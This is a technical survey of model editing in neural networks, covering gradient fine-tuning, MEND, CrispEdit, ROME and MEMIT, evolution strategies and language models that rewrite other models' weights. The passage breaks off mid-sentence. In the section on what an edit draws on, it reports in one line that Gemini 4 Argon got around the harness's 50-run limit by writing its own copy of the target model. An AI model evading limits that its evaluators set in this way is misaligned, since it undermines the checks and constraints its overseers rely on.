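# Editing neural networks without gradients or data: methods, limits, and the functional roles of parameters

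## What an edit is, and what it can be computed from

Model editing means changing chosen weights of a trained neural network so that one behaviour changes and the rest stay the same. For example, an edit might correct a language model that still names a country's previous prime minister. The usual way to change a network is to train it further on examples by gradient descent. Researchers have also found ways to get the new weights from a formula, from sums and differences of existing models' weights, from trial and error, and, since November 2026, from a large language model that reads another network's weights and rewrites them. Most of these methods use at least a little gradient information or data, though it takes some care to tell how much, and people often describe them as working "without gradients" or "without data".

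### Weights, passes and the residual stream

A neural network is a long calculation that uses fixed numbers, called weights or parameters, which were set by training. Even a small language model has hundreds of millions of them. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, has 494 million. The calculation runs in layers, each of which takes a list of numbers (a vector), multiplies it by matrices of weights and outputs the result. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

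To train the network, a program compares its output with the desired output, then works back through the layers to compute the gradient, which is how fast the error changes as each weight changes. This backward pass takes a lot of memory because it needs the intermediate results of every layer. Gradient descent then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and the cycle repeats many times.

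Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token, the residual stream. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, write the rule for one layer as

$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

where $h^{l}$ is the running vector after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is what the attention part of the layer adds, and $m^{l}$ is what its MLP adds. Attention moves information between tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) works on each token separately. Both parts only ever add to the stream, and the model computes its probabilities for the next token from the final sum. If an edit makes one layer add a different vector, every later layer receives the difference, and some of them may amplify it or cancel it.

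### An MLP unit as a key and a value

About two-thirds of a standard transformer's weights sit in its MLPs. Each MLP has thousands of hidden units, and Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed to read every one of them as an entry in a memory. Leaving out constant terms, the output of the layer is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

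Here $x$ is the vector that enters the layer, $k_i$ holds the incoming weights of unit $i$, $v_i$ holds its outgoing weights, and $f$ turns negative numbers into zero. The product $x \cdot k_i$ is large when $x$ points the same way as $k_i$. So the key $k_i$ determines when the unit fires and how strongly, and the value $v_i$ is what the unit adds to the residual stream.

The formula alone does not establish whether people can interpret the keys and values, so Geva and colleagues examined keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They chose 160 keys at random and collected the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns in the passages and found at least one for every key, with an average of 3.6 per key. One key in layer 1 activated on text ending in the word "substitutes", one in layer 13 on text ending in a range of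 times, and one in layer 16 on passages about television shows.

The values were harder to interpret. Multiplying a value by the model's output matrix gives a ranking of next words. In the upper layers, the top word matched the real next word of the key's strongest passage in up to 3.5% of units, which is well above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still uncommon. In layers 1 to 10, the match rate was close to zero. The evidence that keys are interpretable also covers only the passages that activate a unit most, so it doesn't show what else activates the unit weakly. Still, the interpretation has held up fairly well. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these units with sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to split a model's activity into interpretable features, and finds the units only slightly less interpretable.

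Units are awkward to edit individually because many of them act at once. In the model Geva and colleagues studied, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 units in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer as a whole predicted a word that no single active unit predicted. Changing the value of one ordinary unit therefore changes one term in a sum of hundreds. A unit with a very narrow key is more useful for editing because it adds its value only in the intended context.

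Newer models use a gated MLP, in which two sets of incoming weights together form the key. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, work with such units in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Each unit in that model consists of three vectors of 896 numbers, two for the key and one for the value, so rewriting a whole unit changes 2,688 of the model's 494 million weights.

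### What counts as a successful edit

An edit is a change to some weights of a trained network, meant to alter one behaviour and leave the others as they are. The target model is the network being edited. The editor is the person, formula, program or language model that chooses the change.

Changing a network's parameters does not always change what it computes. For example, swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their keys and values, leaves every output unchanged. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists several such transformations. We therefore have to judge an edit by how it changes the network's behaviour.

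Suppose a model answers "Justin Trudeau" when asked who was prime minister of Canada on 1 March 2026. Correcting this to "Mark Carney" is one of the tasks that *IWIBench* (von Csefalvay, Doma and colleagues, 2026) sets for language models that edit other models. The edit has efficacy if the target model now gives Carney's name in reply to the question the editor worked on, generalisation if it gives the same answer to rewordings of that question, and specificity if unrelated outputs do not change. An edit lacks specificity if, for example, the model then gets other facts about Canada wrong, names Carney as the leader of another country, or misuses the word "Mark". One editor in these tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, at first made its edit too strong, and the target model produced strings of "Mark".

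An edit can also affect general abilities beyond the neighbourhood of the fact, such as arithmetic, reasoning and writing fluent prose. A quick way to check these is to measure perplexity, which is how badly the model predicts ordinary text (lower is better), often together with accuracy on a standard test such as the ARC-Easy science questions.

An edit can score well on one of these measures and badly on another. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on single false facts. Efficacy reached 100% and generalisation 96.6%, but specificity fell from 83.0% to 10.3%. For almost nine in ten questions about neighbouring subjects, the edited model gave the inserted answer a higher probability than the correct one. An edit can also damage a model's general ability. Skianis and Likas report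 an edit that made Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, add seven to any number with 100% accuracy but raised its perplexity from 12.9 to 270.

Published specificity scores also deserve the most suspicion. Tests usually compare the edited model's answers with reference answers from a dataset, but a model can disagree with those answers even without an edit. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 test questions before any edit, and its answers agreed with the reference in only about 33% of cases. Even among those, it matched the reference string exactly only about 0.5% of the time ("MIT" fails if the dataset has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology"). On the questions it got wrong, the model still scored 37.6% on a common token-by-token measure, because the later words of an answer are easy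 to guess from the earlier ones.

Their remedy is to compare the model with itself. For an unrelated question $q$, they measure the distance

$$d\big(f_{\theta}(q),\, f_{\theta^*}(q)\big)$$

between the model's output probabilities with the old weights $\theta$ and with the new weights $\theta^*$. This fits the definition of an edit better than the usual tests do. The rest of the behaviour should stay as it was, including the mistakes.

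### What an edit draws on

The information in an edit can come from six sources: gradients, forward passes of the target model, labelled examples (inputs with the right outputs), unlabelled text for statistics about how the network normally behaves, previously fine-tuned weights, and the editor's own knowledge. "Without gradients" rules out only the first. "Without data" should rule out the labelled examples and the unlabelled text, but people often use it to mean only that there was no training set.

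A method can work without gradients and still need data, as evolution strategies show. They make many copies of a model with small random changes to the weights, score each copy on a task, and move the weights towards the changes that scored well. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used this method to adjust all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. It needs no backward pass, but it needs a very large number of forward passes, and the task that supplies the scores is a kind of data. Whether the method counts as gradient-free is also partly a matter of terminology. A close relative runs the model twice per step to estimate the slope of the error along one random direction, and *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) calls this a gradient estimator.

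Closed-form fact edits use a formula to compute the new weights in one step, but two of the formula's inputs take a lot of computation, one using data and the other gradients. In the method of Meng, Bau and colleagues, the first is a table of statistics from 100,000 internal activations, which they collected by running the model on Wikipedia. The second is the fact's value vector, the output that the edited matrix should return for the subject. They find it with up to 20 steps of gradient descent, which adjust only this vector and not the weights. The only labelled example is the new fact itself.

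Weight arithmetic subtracts a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights, then adds the difference to another copy of the model or subtracts it from that copy. These steps need no gradients, examples or forward passes, but the earlier fine-tuning required all three.

When a language model is the editor, its own knowledge is the input to watch. In weight-space programming, a language model reads and changes the target's weights directly, without gradient descent. Skianis and Likas gave their editors sixteen example pairs for a simple task, such as words and their opposites. The test software rejected any code that computed gradients, and the target could run at most 50 times, on up to 64 sequences each time. Google's Gemini 4 Argon got around the run limit by writing its own version of the target model and testing edits on that. The first experiments of this kind, at MIT, also used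 practice problems and up to 50 rounds of forward passes, according to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report.

Skianis and Likas then deleted the sixteen answers and gave Gemini 4 Argon only the inputs and a one-sentence statement of the task. Fourteen of 18 runs finished, with a mean accuracy of 94% on unseen items. In cases where the runs with and without labels both finished, accuracy was 94% with labels and 93% without. Including the unfinished runs as they stood lowers the figure without labels to 83%. Gemini had supplied its own data, writing 64 pairs in one run on opposites.

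They also tried the reverse, forbidding editors to use any task data beyond the sixteen pairs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell from 92.6% to 81.0%, below the 86.5% to 88.2% that fine-tuning reached on the same pairs. Gemini 4 Argon lost 5.4 points and stayed roughly level with fine-tuning. Evidently, a fair amount of the missing data had come from the editors themselves. Editors can supply opposites and capital cities this way, but presumably not a company's private records, about which they have no information.

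Ok and Lee (2026) take this furthest in *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, where language models write small networks from scratch. Given ten labelled science questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a two-layer transformer that answered 36.1% of the four-option test questions correctly. A two-layer transformer trained by gradient descent on 3,358 labelled questions scored 29.8%. Both scores are modest, since guessing gives 25%, but nearly all the science in the written network came from Claude.

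| Method | Gradients | Forward passes | Labelled examples | Unlabelled text | Earlier fine-tuned weights | Editor's own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Closed-form fact edit | only for the value vector | yes | the new fact | yes | no | no |
| Weight arithmetic | only in the earlier fine-tuning | none for the sum | only in the earlier fine-tuning | no | yes | no |
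| Evolutionary search | no | very many | yes, or a scored task | no | no | no |
| Weight-space programming | no | a limited number | from none to thousands | sometimes | no | yes |

### Why anyone wants such edits

The reason people give most often for avoiding training is that it takes too many resources. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues point out that retraining a large model because one fact has changed is disproportionate. The closed-form edit of Meng, Bau and colleagues takes about two seconds on one graphics processor for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. Skianis and Likas left out full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-weight model because it would have needed about 120 GB of memory. The argument is weaker when a language model does the editing. Runs on the smallest target cost about \$1 each with GPT-6 Astra and \$4 to \$7 with the other language models, and fine-tuning so small a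 model on sixteen examples is almost certainly cheaper.

Sometimes the only data for an edit is one sentence, such as a sentence naming a new prime minister, and there are no examples to train on. In other cases the examples exist, but the goal has no usable gradient. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses evolution strategies because its score depends on how the model's answer to a question fits with its separate reply about whether it knows the answer.

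Edits can also be more precise than fine-tuning, in that they change fewer weights. In Skianis and Likas's experiments, the edits by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 changed a median of 8,512 weights, or 0.002% of the model. LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources, changed 22 million, and full fine-tuning changed practically all 494 million. The three methods' accuracies were within about two points of each other. But an edit that changes many weights can still be simple. A rank-one update, which is one column vector times one row vector, alters about 4.4 million entries of a matrix in this model but contains only about 5,800 independent numbers. Changing few weights also doesn't guarantee few side effects. After a set of 16 edits by Gemini 4 Argon, the target model's accuracy on other tasks fell by 13 points on average, though two of those edits changed just 4,478 weights.

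The last reason is scientific, because an edit can test a hypothesis about how a network works. Meng, Bau and colleagues intended their method for this purpose, not as a practical tool. They reasoned that if they were right about where GPT stores facts, writing a new fact there should change the answer under every wording and leave neighbouring facts alone. This is a demanding test only if the change is derived from a claim about what the weights do. Gradient descent can install a fact without anyone understanding the weights, and trying fifty variants and keeping the best is closer to training the network than to working out what its weights do.

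## Edits computed from gradients

An editor that can run a backward pass does not have to work out which weights to change. The gradient $g$ of the error $L$ on a training example predicts the effect of any small change $\Delta$ to the weights $\theta$:

$$L(\theta + \Delta) \approx L(\theta) + g \cdot \Delta$$

The error falls fastest when $\Delta$ points directly against $g$. A backward pass computes the whole gradient and takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes. Finding the gradient by trial would require nudging each weight in turn and rerunning the model each time.

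The prediction is accurate only near the current weights, which is why training takes many small steps. It also covers only the examples used to compute $L$. For example, the gradient for a question about the British prime minister doesn't predict how the same step will affect answers to questions about football.

### How one step reaches other inputs

A short derivation shows where the side effects come from. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $u$ by a matrix $W$, and let $\delta$ be the gradient of the error with respect to the layer's output. The weight $W_{ij}$ affects only output $i$, in proportion to input $j$, so its gradient is $\delta_i u_j$. For one token, the gradient of the whole matrix is therefore the outer product $\delta u^\top$, as Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, prove. A step of size $\alpha$ gives $W' = W - \alpha\,\delta u^\top$,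 which is a rank-one update. For some other input $u'$, the new matrix returns

$$W'u' = Wu' - \alpha\,(u \cdot u')\,\delta$$

The step therefore pushes the layer's output along the same line $\delta$ for every input, by an amount that depends on how much the input overlaps with $u$. A rewording with a similar vector gets the new answer, but so does a question about a neighbouring subject if its vector is similar. A rewording with a very different vector keeps the old answer. This is the simplest case, since real fine-tuning adds up many tokens, steps and layers, but it already shows the two usual failures of editing, which are changing answers about other subjects and missing some rewordings.

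*Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) measured how much edits damaged an image classifier with an error rate of 6.3%. Each of 1,000 separate edits used gradient descent to make the network give a randomly chosen label to one test image. This took 3.5 steps on average and shifted the error rate on the whole test set by 3.8 percentage points. Most of the damage was to images of the class the network had originally assigned to the edited image, as the overlap formula would suggest. Using RMSProp, which scales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradient, reduced the shift to 1.8 points when only one part of the network was changed, while the popular Adam optimiser raised it to 19.4.

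Language models have the same problem, as Meng, Bau and colleagues' edits to GPT-J showed. The obvious remedy is to penalize changed predictions on unrelated text. Mitchell and colleagues tried this when editing GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion weights, to continue Wikipedia passages in a chosen way. The penalty cut the rise in perplexity from 0.195 to 0.026, but the success rate, averaged over the original passage and shortened versions of it, fell from 55% to 40%.

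### Training a model, or an editor, for good edits

Sinitsin and colleagues proposed to prepare the network in advance, so that ordinary gradient steps would do less harm. During training, their program repeatedly picks an example and a new label, edits the network with up to $k$ gradient steps to get weights $\hat\theta$, and then adjusts the original weights $\theta$ to lower

$$L_{\text{base}}(\theta) + c_{\text{edit}}\,L_{\text{edit}}(\hat\theta) + c_{\text{loc}}\,D\big(p_\theta,\, p_{\hat\theta}\big)$$

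The three terms measure error on the network's normal task, failure of the edit, and how much the edit changes the network's predictions. Since $\hat\theta$ depends on $\theta$ through the editing steps, training also requires computing gradients through those steps.

On the image classifier, this reduced the side effects from 1.8 to 0.9 points and left the error rate at 6.3%. A larger weight $c_{\text{loc}}$ reduced them to 0.65 points but raised the error rate to 7.2%. In a German–English translation model, each edit lowered the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, by an average of 0.17 points instead of 0.76. The edits also affected similar pictures. After an edit on one difficult photograph, the network gave the new label to that photograph's closest match in the test set about 86% of the time.

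However, the method changes the model before any edit is made, and it takes so much memory that Mitchell and colleagues could not run it on models with billions of weights. Their own method, MEND, trains a small separate network to improve the gradient and leaves the model unchanged until an edit is made.

A network that took a whole gradient as input would be enormous, because a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns has 100 million entries. MEND gets around this with the outer product, since $u$ and $\delta$ have only 20,000 numbers between them. An edit goes as follows:

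1. Run the model on the question and the desired answer, and store the input $u$ of each matrix to be changed.
2. Run a backward pass to get $\delta$ for each matrix.
3. Feed $u$ and $\delta$ to the small network, which returns new vectors $\tilde u$ and $\tilde\delta$.
4. Replace $W$ with $W - \alpha\,\tilde\delta\,\tilde u^\top$, summed over the tokens.

At the start of training, the small network returns $u$ and $\delta$ almost unchanged, apart from a rescaling, so MEND begins close to an ordinary fine-tuning step and learns to depart from it. MEND's training loss is $0.1\,L_e + L_{\text{loc}}$, where $L_e$ is the edited model's error on a reworded version of the question and $L_{\text{loc}}$ is the change in its predictions on a randomly chosen unrelated input. The rewording and the unrelated input provide information that the gradient of a single example lacks.

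On GPT-Neo, 81% of MEND's edits succeeded, against 55% for fine-tuning, and perplexity rose less. On question answering with the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL, the gap was much smaller, 89% against 87%. MEND could also apply several edits at once by adding them together. When it applied 125 edits to a small question-answering model, 67% succeeded, compared with 11% for editable training.

After MEND changed a T5 model's answer for the British prime minister from Theresa May to Boris Johnson, the model also gave the new name when asked "Who is the UK PM?" But when MEND edited a larger T5 model to name Opel as the maker of the Astra, the model also named Opel as the maker of the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf, though it still assigned the Mustang to Ford. Mitchell and colleagues attribute such errors to the unrelated inputs used in training, which were too easy because a randomly chosen question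 is rarely about another car.

*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi et al., 2026) used MEND to make 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. None of them worked, and accuracy on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test, fell from 69.5% to 22.9%, which is no better than guessing. This is probably because MEND's small network learned to correct the gradients of the original model, and every edit moves the weights further from that model. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports that even successful MEND edits can be lost in later fine-tuning on unrelated data, and that the share lost grows with the number of edits.

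### Fine-tuning reconsidered

Plain fine-tuning works better for model editing than earlier comparisons suggested. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) noticed that those comparisons had trained the model on one fact until it had learned it, then moved on to the next and never returned. When they taught Llama-3-8B-Instruct 1,000 facts this way, the model retained 96% of the last 200 facts at the end but only 51% of the first 200. Going through the whole list repeatedly, as in normal training, raised overall efficacy from 75.3% to 99.7%. Averaging the gradients of several facts before each update then reduced the damage to the model's general abilities.

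With these changes, and with training limited to one well-chosen part of the network, they put 100,000 facts into Qwen2.5-72B. Efficacy was 99.8% and generalisation 57.6%, and the model's average score on general tests fell from 64.8 to 62.5. However, the editor has to keep the old facts and train on them again whenever new ones arrive. For longer passages, *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) likewise found that fine-tuning with carefully chosen settings beat specialised editors on nearly every measure, and suggested that poor settings had caused the earlier failures.

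### Edits confined to flat directions

The most developed recent method in this line, CrispEdit, keeps fine-tuning but blocks some of its movements. Ikram and colleagues state the problem as

$$\min_\theta\, L_{\text{edit}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad (\theta - \theta_0)^\top G\,(\theta - \theta_0) \le \varepsilon$$

where $\theta_0$ are the original weights and $G$ is a curvature matrix. The expression with $G$ approximates how far the model's outputs on a body of reference text drift when the weights move. In most directions they hardly drift at all, and the edit can use those directions freely. Ordinary curvature, computed from the error itself, gives a reliable limit only if training has reached a minimum, which is rare for language models. Ikram and colleagues therefore use the Gauss–Newton form of $G$, which depends on how the outputs respond to the weights and doesn't need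 this assumption.

The difficulty is size. One MLP matrix in Llama-3-8B has about 59 million weights, so its $G$ would have more than $10^{15}$ entries. CrispEdit uses a standard approximation called K-FAC:

$$G \approx \mathbb{E}[u u^\top] \otimes \mathbb{E}[\delta \delta^\top]$$

These are the same kinds of vectors that MEND takes as input, now averaged over the reference text, and the two small matrices have about 222 million entries in total. Each small matrix has a set of characteristic directions (eigenvectors), and each of these has a strength $\lambda$ (an eigenvalue). Pairing input direction $j$ with output direction $i$ gives a direction in the space of weights, with curvature $\lambda_i^{\text{out}}\lambda_j^{\text{in}}$. At every training step, the program rotates the gradient $Q$ into these directions, deletes the entries with high curvature, and rotates it back:

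$$Q' = U_{\text{out}}\big((U_{\text{out}}^\top Q\, U_{\text{in}}) \odot M\big)\,U_{\text{in}}^\top$$

The columns of $U_{\text{out}}$ and $U_{\text{in}}$ are the characteristic directions, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $M$ has ones where the curvature is below a threshold and zeros elsewhere. The program computes the curvature once and can reuse it for later edits.

Ikram and colleagues taught Llama-3-8B-Instruct 3,000 facts from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, and measured efficacy in several ways. The usual test checks each token of the model's answer after supplying the correct tokens before it. The stricter tests let the model write its own answer, with or without an instruction to answer the question, and use another language model to grade it.

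| Method | Usual test | Own answer, with instruction | Own answer, question only | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 25.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 73.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 99.1% | 46.8% | 9.9% | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 99.1% | 69.5% | 25.2% | 75.5% |
| CrispEdit | 99.1% | 80.5% | 57.4% | 76.0% |

The usual test does not distinguish between the last three methods. For example, it does not detect that a fine-tuned model, when asked about the status of a rare bird, writes "endangered species" over and over without stopping. CrispEdit edited all 3,000 facts in about four minutes, roughly as long as plain fine-tuning took. It also needed little reference text. With 100 reference examples, efficacy with the instruction was 74.2%, and the maths score was intact.

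These results are strong, but less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. The one-layer method in the table comes from Yang, Tang and colleagues, who reported 99% for it on the same model and dataset with similar marking, so settings evidently matter a great deal. On the other two datasets, when the model was given only the question, CrispEdit scored 38% and 28%, while AlphaEdit, a closed-form editor, scored 51% and 74% but did more harm to general abilities. On the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, CrispEdit lowered the instruction-following score from 48.3% to 32.8%.

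Specificity on CounterFact, a dataset of false facts with questions about neighbouring subjects, fell from 89.4% to 55.2%, while scores on the general tests barely moved. The reference text was a sample of Wikipedia, which presumably contained little about those neighbouring subjects. Changing the weights in a direction that barely affects the loss on general text can still greatly affect the loss on those questions.

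Blocking more directions is not an easy way out. When Ikram and colleagues raised the share of curvature that the projection removes from 70% to 99%, efficacy on ZsRE fell from 80.5% to 37.8%, with no clear gain in general abilities. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, argue that such projections also delete what the edit itself needs. They compute the update by a formula and replace the hard limit with a penalty

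$$\lambda \sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\,\Delta_{ij}^2$$

where $F_{ij}$ is the average squared gradient of a weight over 1,000 MMLU questions. Every weight may still change, but changes to sensitive ones cost more. On CounterFact, this gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 99.9% efficacy, 90.9% generalisation and 75.7% specificity, slightly better than AlphaEdit on all three. They did not include CrispEdit in that comparison, so it remains unclear which approach is better.

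Some allowance for curvature does seem worthwhile. In a test on GPT-2, *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) found that edits that ignored curvature disturbed the probabilities of other tokens about 10.6 times as much as edits that allowed for it. The edits were applied only while the model answered a question and were not stored in its weights.

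### Why success says little about the weights

None of these methods requires a theory of what any weight does, which is why they work on image classifiers, translation models and language models. Yang, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned 160 parts of Llama-3-8B one at a time, covering attention and MLPs in all 32 layers, and fine-tuning almost any one of them taught the model the new facts with near-perfect efficacy. A successful gradient edit is therefore very weak evidence that the model stored the fact in the weights that changed.

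Generalisation did depend on the location. It was highest in the early layers, roughly the third to the eighth, fell in the middle layers and rose somewhat in later ones. The researchers learned this by testing the edited models and had no reason to expect it from the gradient. Gradient methods can take other inputs into account only through more examples, such as MEND's rewordings or CrispEdit's reference text. To make sure that a model still answers that Volkswagen makes the Golf after an edit about the Astra, the examples have to include a question about the Golf or one much like it.

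## Writing a fact into a weight matrix by formula

A closed-form fact edit uses a table of statistics instead of extra examples to protect the model's outputs on unrelated inputs. The best-known formula is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from Meng, Bau and colleagues, and many later formulas are variations on it. Suppose a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the edit should change this to "Paris".

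### The ROME update

ROME changes one MLP's second matrix, $W$, which holds the outgoing weights of all the MLP's units. The input to $W$ is a vector $k$ that lists how strongly each unit fires, and the MLP adds the output, $Wk$, to the residual stream. At the last token of "Space Needle", $k$ stands for the subject, and Meng, Bau and colleagues suppose that $Wk$ carries what the layer has stored about it. They call $k$ the fact's key vector and $Wk$ its value vector. Both terms refer to the whole layer, whereas the key of a single unit is its own set of incoming weights.

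The editor needs a value vector $v$ that would make the model answer "Paris", and then a new matrix $W'$ with $W'k = v$. Infinitely many matrices qualify. In GPT-2 XL, the condition fixes 1,600 numbers, and $W$ has about 10 million. ROME takes the matrix that changes the outputs for ordinary inputs as little as possible. Writing $\Delta = W' - W$ for the change and $r = v - Wk$ for the gap between the wanted output and the present one, the problem is

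$$\min_{\Delta}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\Delta K\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta k = r$$

The columns of $K$ are key vectors from ordinary text, and $\|\cdot\|^2$ adds up the squares of all entries. Since $\|\Delta K\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}(\Delta K K^\top \Delta^\top)$, the text matters only through the second-moment matrix $C = KK^\top$, whose entries record how strongly each pair of units fires together. The method of Lagrange multipliers introduces a vector $\Lambda$, with one multiplier per output, and sets the derivative of $\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{tr}(\Delta C \Delta^\top) - \Lambda^\top(\Delta k - r)$ to zero. This gives

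$$\Delta C = \Lambda k^\top, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta = \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^\top$$

The condition $\Delta k = r$ then fixes $\Lambda$, and the result is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

The derivative appears only in the proof, so applying the formula takes no backward pass. Meng, Bau and colleagues reach the same result by assuming that training had already made $W$ the best memory of its contents in the least-squares sense. The proof above doesn't need that assumption.

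The change is a rank-one update, and its effect on any other key vector $k'$ follows directly:

$$W'k' = Wk' + \frac{k^\top C^{-1} k'}{k^\top C^{-1} k}\; r$$

As with a single gradient step, the side effect depends on how much the two inputs overlap, but here $C^{-1}$ discounts overlap in directions that ordinary text uses heavily. Tian, He and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for several edits at once in *AnyEdit++*. The other edits disturb any one edit by at most the sum of their sizes, each multiplied by an overlap of this kind.

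### A two-by-two example

Let $W$ be the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged. The edit should make it return $v = (0, 1)$ for $k = (1, 0)$, so the gap is $r = (-1, 1)$. Another input, $k' = (0.6, 0.8)$, should keep its output.

If the editor ignores the statistics and sets $C$ to the identity, the update points along $k$ itself, and

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

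The output for $k$ is now $(0, 1)$, but the output for $k'$ has moved from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0, 1.4)$. To prevent this, the editor can remove from $k$ the part that lies along $k'$. That leaves $(1, 0) - 0.6\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, -0.48)$, which is orthogonal to $k'$. An update in this direction gives

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.75 \\ 1 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

which returns $(0, 1)$ for $k$ and still returns $(0.6, 0.8)$ for $k'$. ROME falls between the two. If ordinary inputs have ten times as much mean-square strength along $k'$ as at right angles to it, $C^{-1}k$ points along $(0.676, -0.432)$, and most of the side effect disappears.

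| Direction of the update | Output for $k$ | Output for $k'$ | Size of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$, no protection | $(0, 1)$ | $(0, 1.4)$ | 1.41 |
| $(0.676, -0.432)$, ROME | $(0, 1)$ | $(0.51, 0.89)$ | 1.68 |
| $(0.64, -0.48)$, full protection | $(0, 1)$ | $(0.6, 0.8)$ | 1.77 |

Protecting $k'$ makes the edit larger, which changes the output more for some other inputs. For $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is orthogonal to $k'$, the unprotected edit moves the output by 1.13 and the fully protected one by 1.77. The required edit also grows steeply as $k$ and $k'$ become more alike. If $k'$ were $(0.96, 0.28)$, full protection would need an edit of size 5.05, and if $k'$ pointed the same way as $k$, no matrix could change the output for $k$ while fully protecting $k'$. Changing one fact about a subject while protecting another is therefore hard with this kind of edit if both facts share a key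 vector.

### Choosing the layer by causal tracing

The formula works for any matrix, so the editor still has to pick one. Meng, Bau and colleagues did this with causal tracing, a procedure that compares three kinds of forward pass on the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" as usual, and the program stores every intermediate vector.
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer, so the model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about.
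3. In the restored run, the program adds the same noise but puts back one clean vector, at one layer and one token. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" over the corrupted run is the causal effect of that vector.

They averaged the effects over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. The probability of the right answer was 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.5% in the corrupted ones. Restoring vectors near the output, just before the answer, helped a lot, as expected. More surprisingly, so did restoring a single vector in the middle of the network at the last token of the subject. At layer 15, this recovered 8.7 points, almost half the loss.

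Restoring the output of any single MLP or attention layer made almost no difference, so they restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers together to separate the effect of the MLPs from that of attention. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When they held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values, restoring a vector in the lowest layers had no effect, so the vector's influence must have passed through the MLPs above it. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts while the model reads the last token of the subject, and they placed ROME's edits at layer 18 of 48.

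Causal tracing needs no gradients, but its results are averages that don't fit every fact. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", yet ROME would still write the new fact at "Player". Tracing also needs strong noise, because at a third of the usual strength the effects became too small to tell apart. When Meng, Bau and colleagues tried ROME at many layers and tokens, it worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, as tracing had suggested. However, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) disputes that tracing identifies the best layer to edit. Many later users skip tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, applies ROME to moral judgements at the default layer of a software toolkit.

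### Many facts at once

ROME inserts one fact, and it does so exactly. With thousands of facts, exactness becomes expensive because some of their key vectors are bound to be similar. MEMIT, the method of Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, therefore replaces the strict condition with a penalty. Put the key vectors of the new facts into the columns of $K_1$ and their gaps into the columns of $R$. The best compromise between closing the gaps and leaving ordinary outputs alone minimises

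$$\|\Delta K_1 - R\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}(\Delta C_0 \Delta^\top), \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^\top]$$

where $\mathbb{E}[kk^\top]$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\Delta C_0 + (\Delta K_1 - R)K_1^\top = 0$, and hence

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top \big(C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top\big)^{-1}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the importance of old outputs relative to new facts, and 15,000 is a typical value. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT are both designed to preserve old outputs and memorise new ones, and differ only in whether the new ones must be memorised exactly.

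How far MEMIT falls short is easy to calculate for a single fact. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, show that

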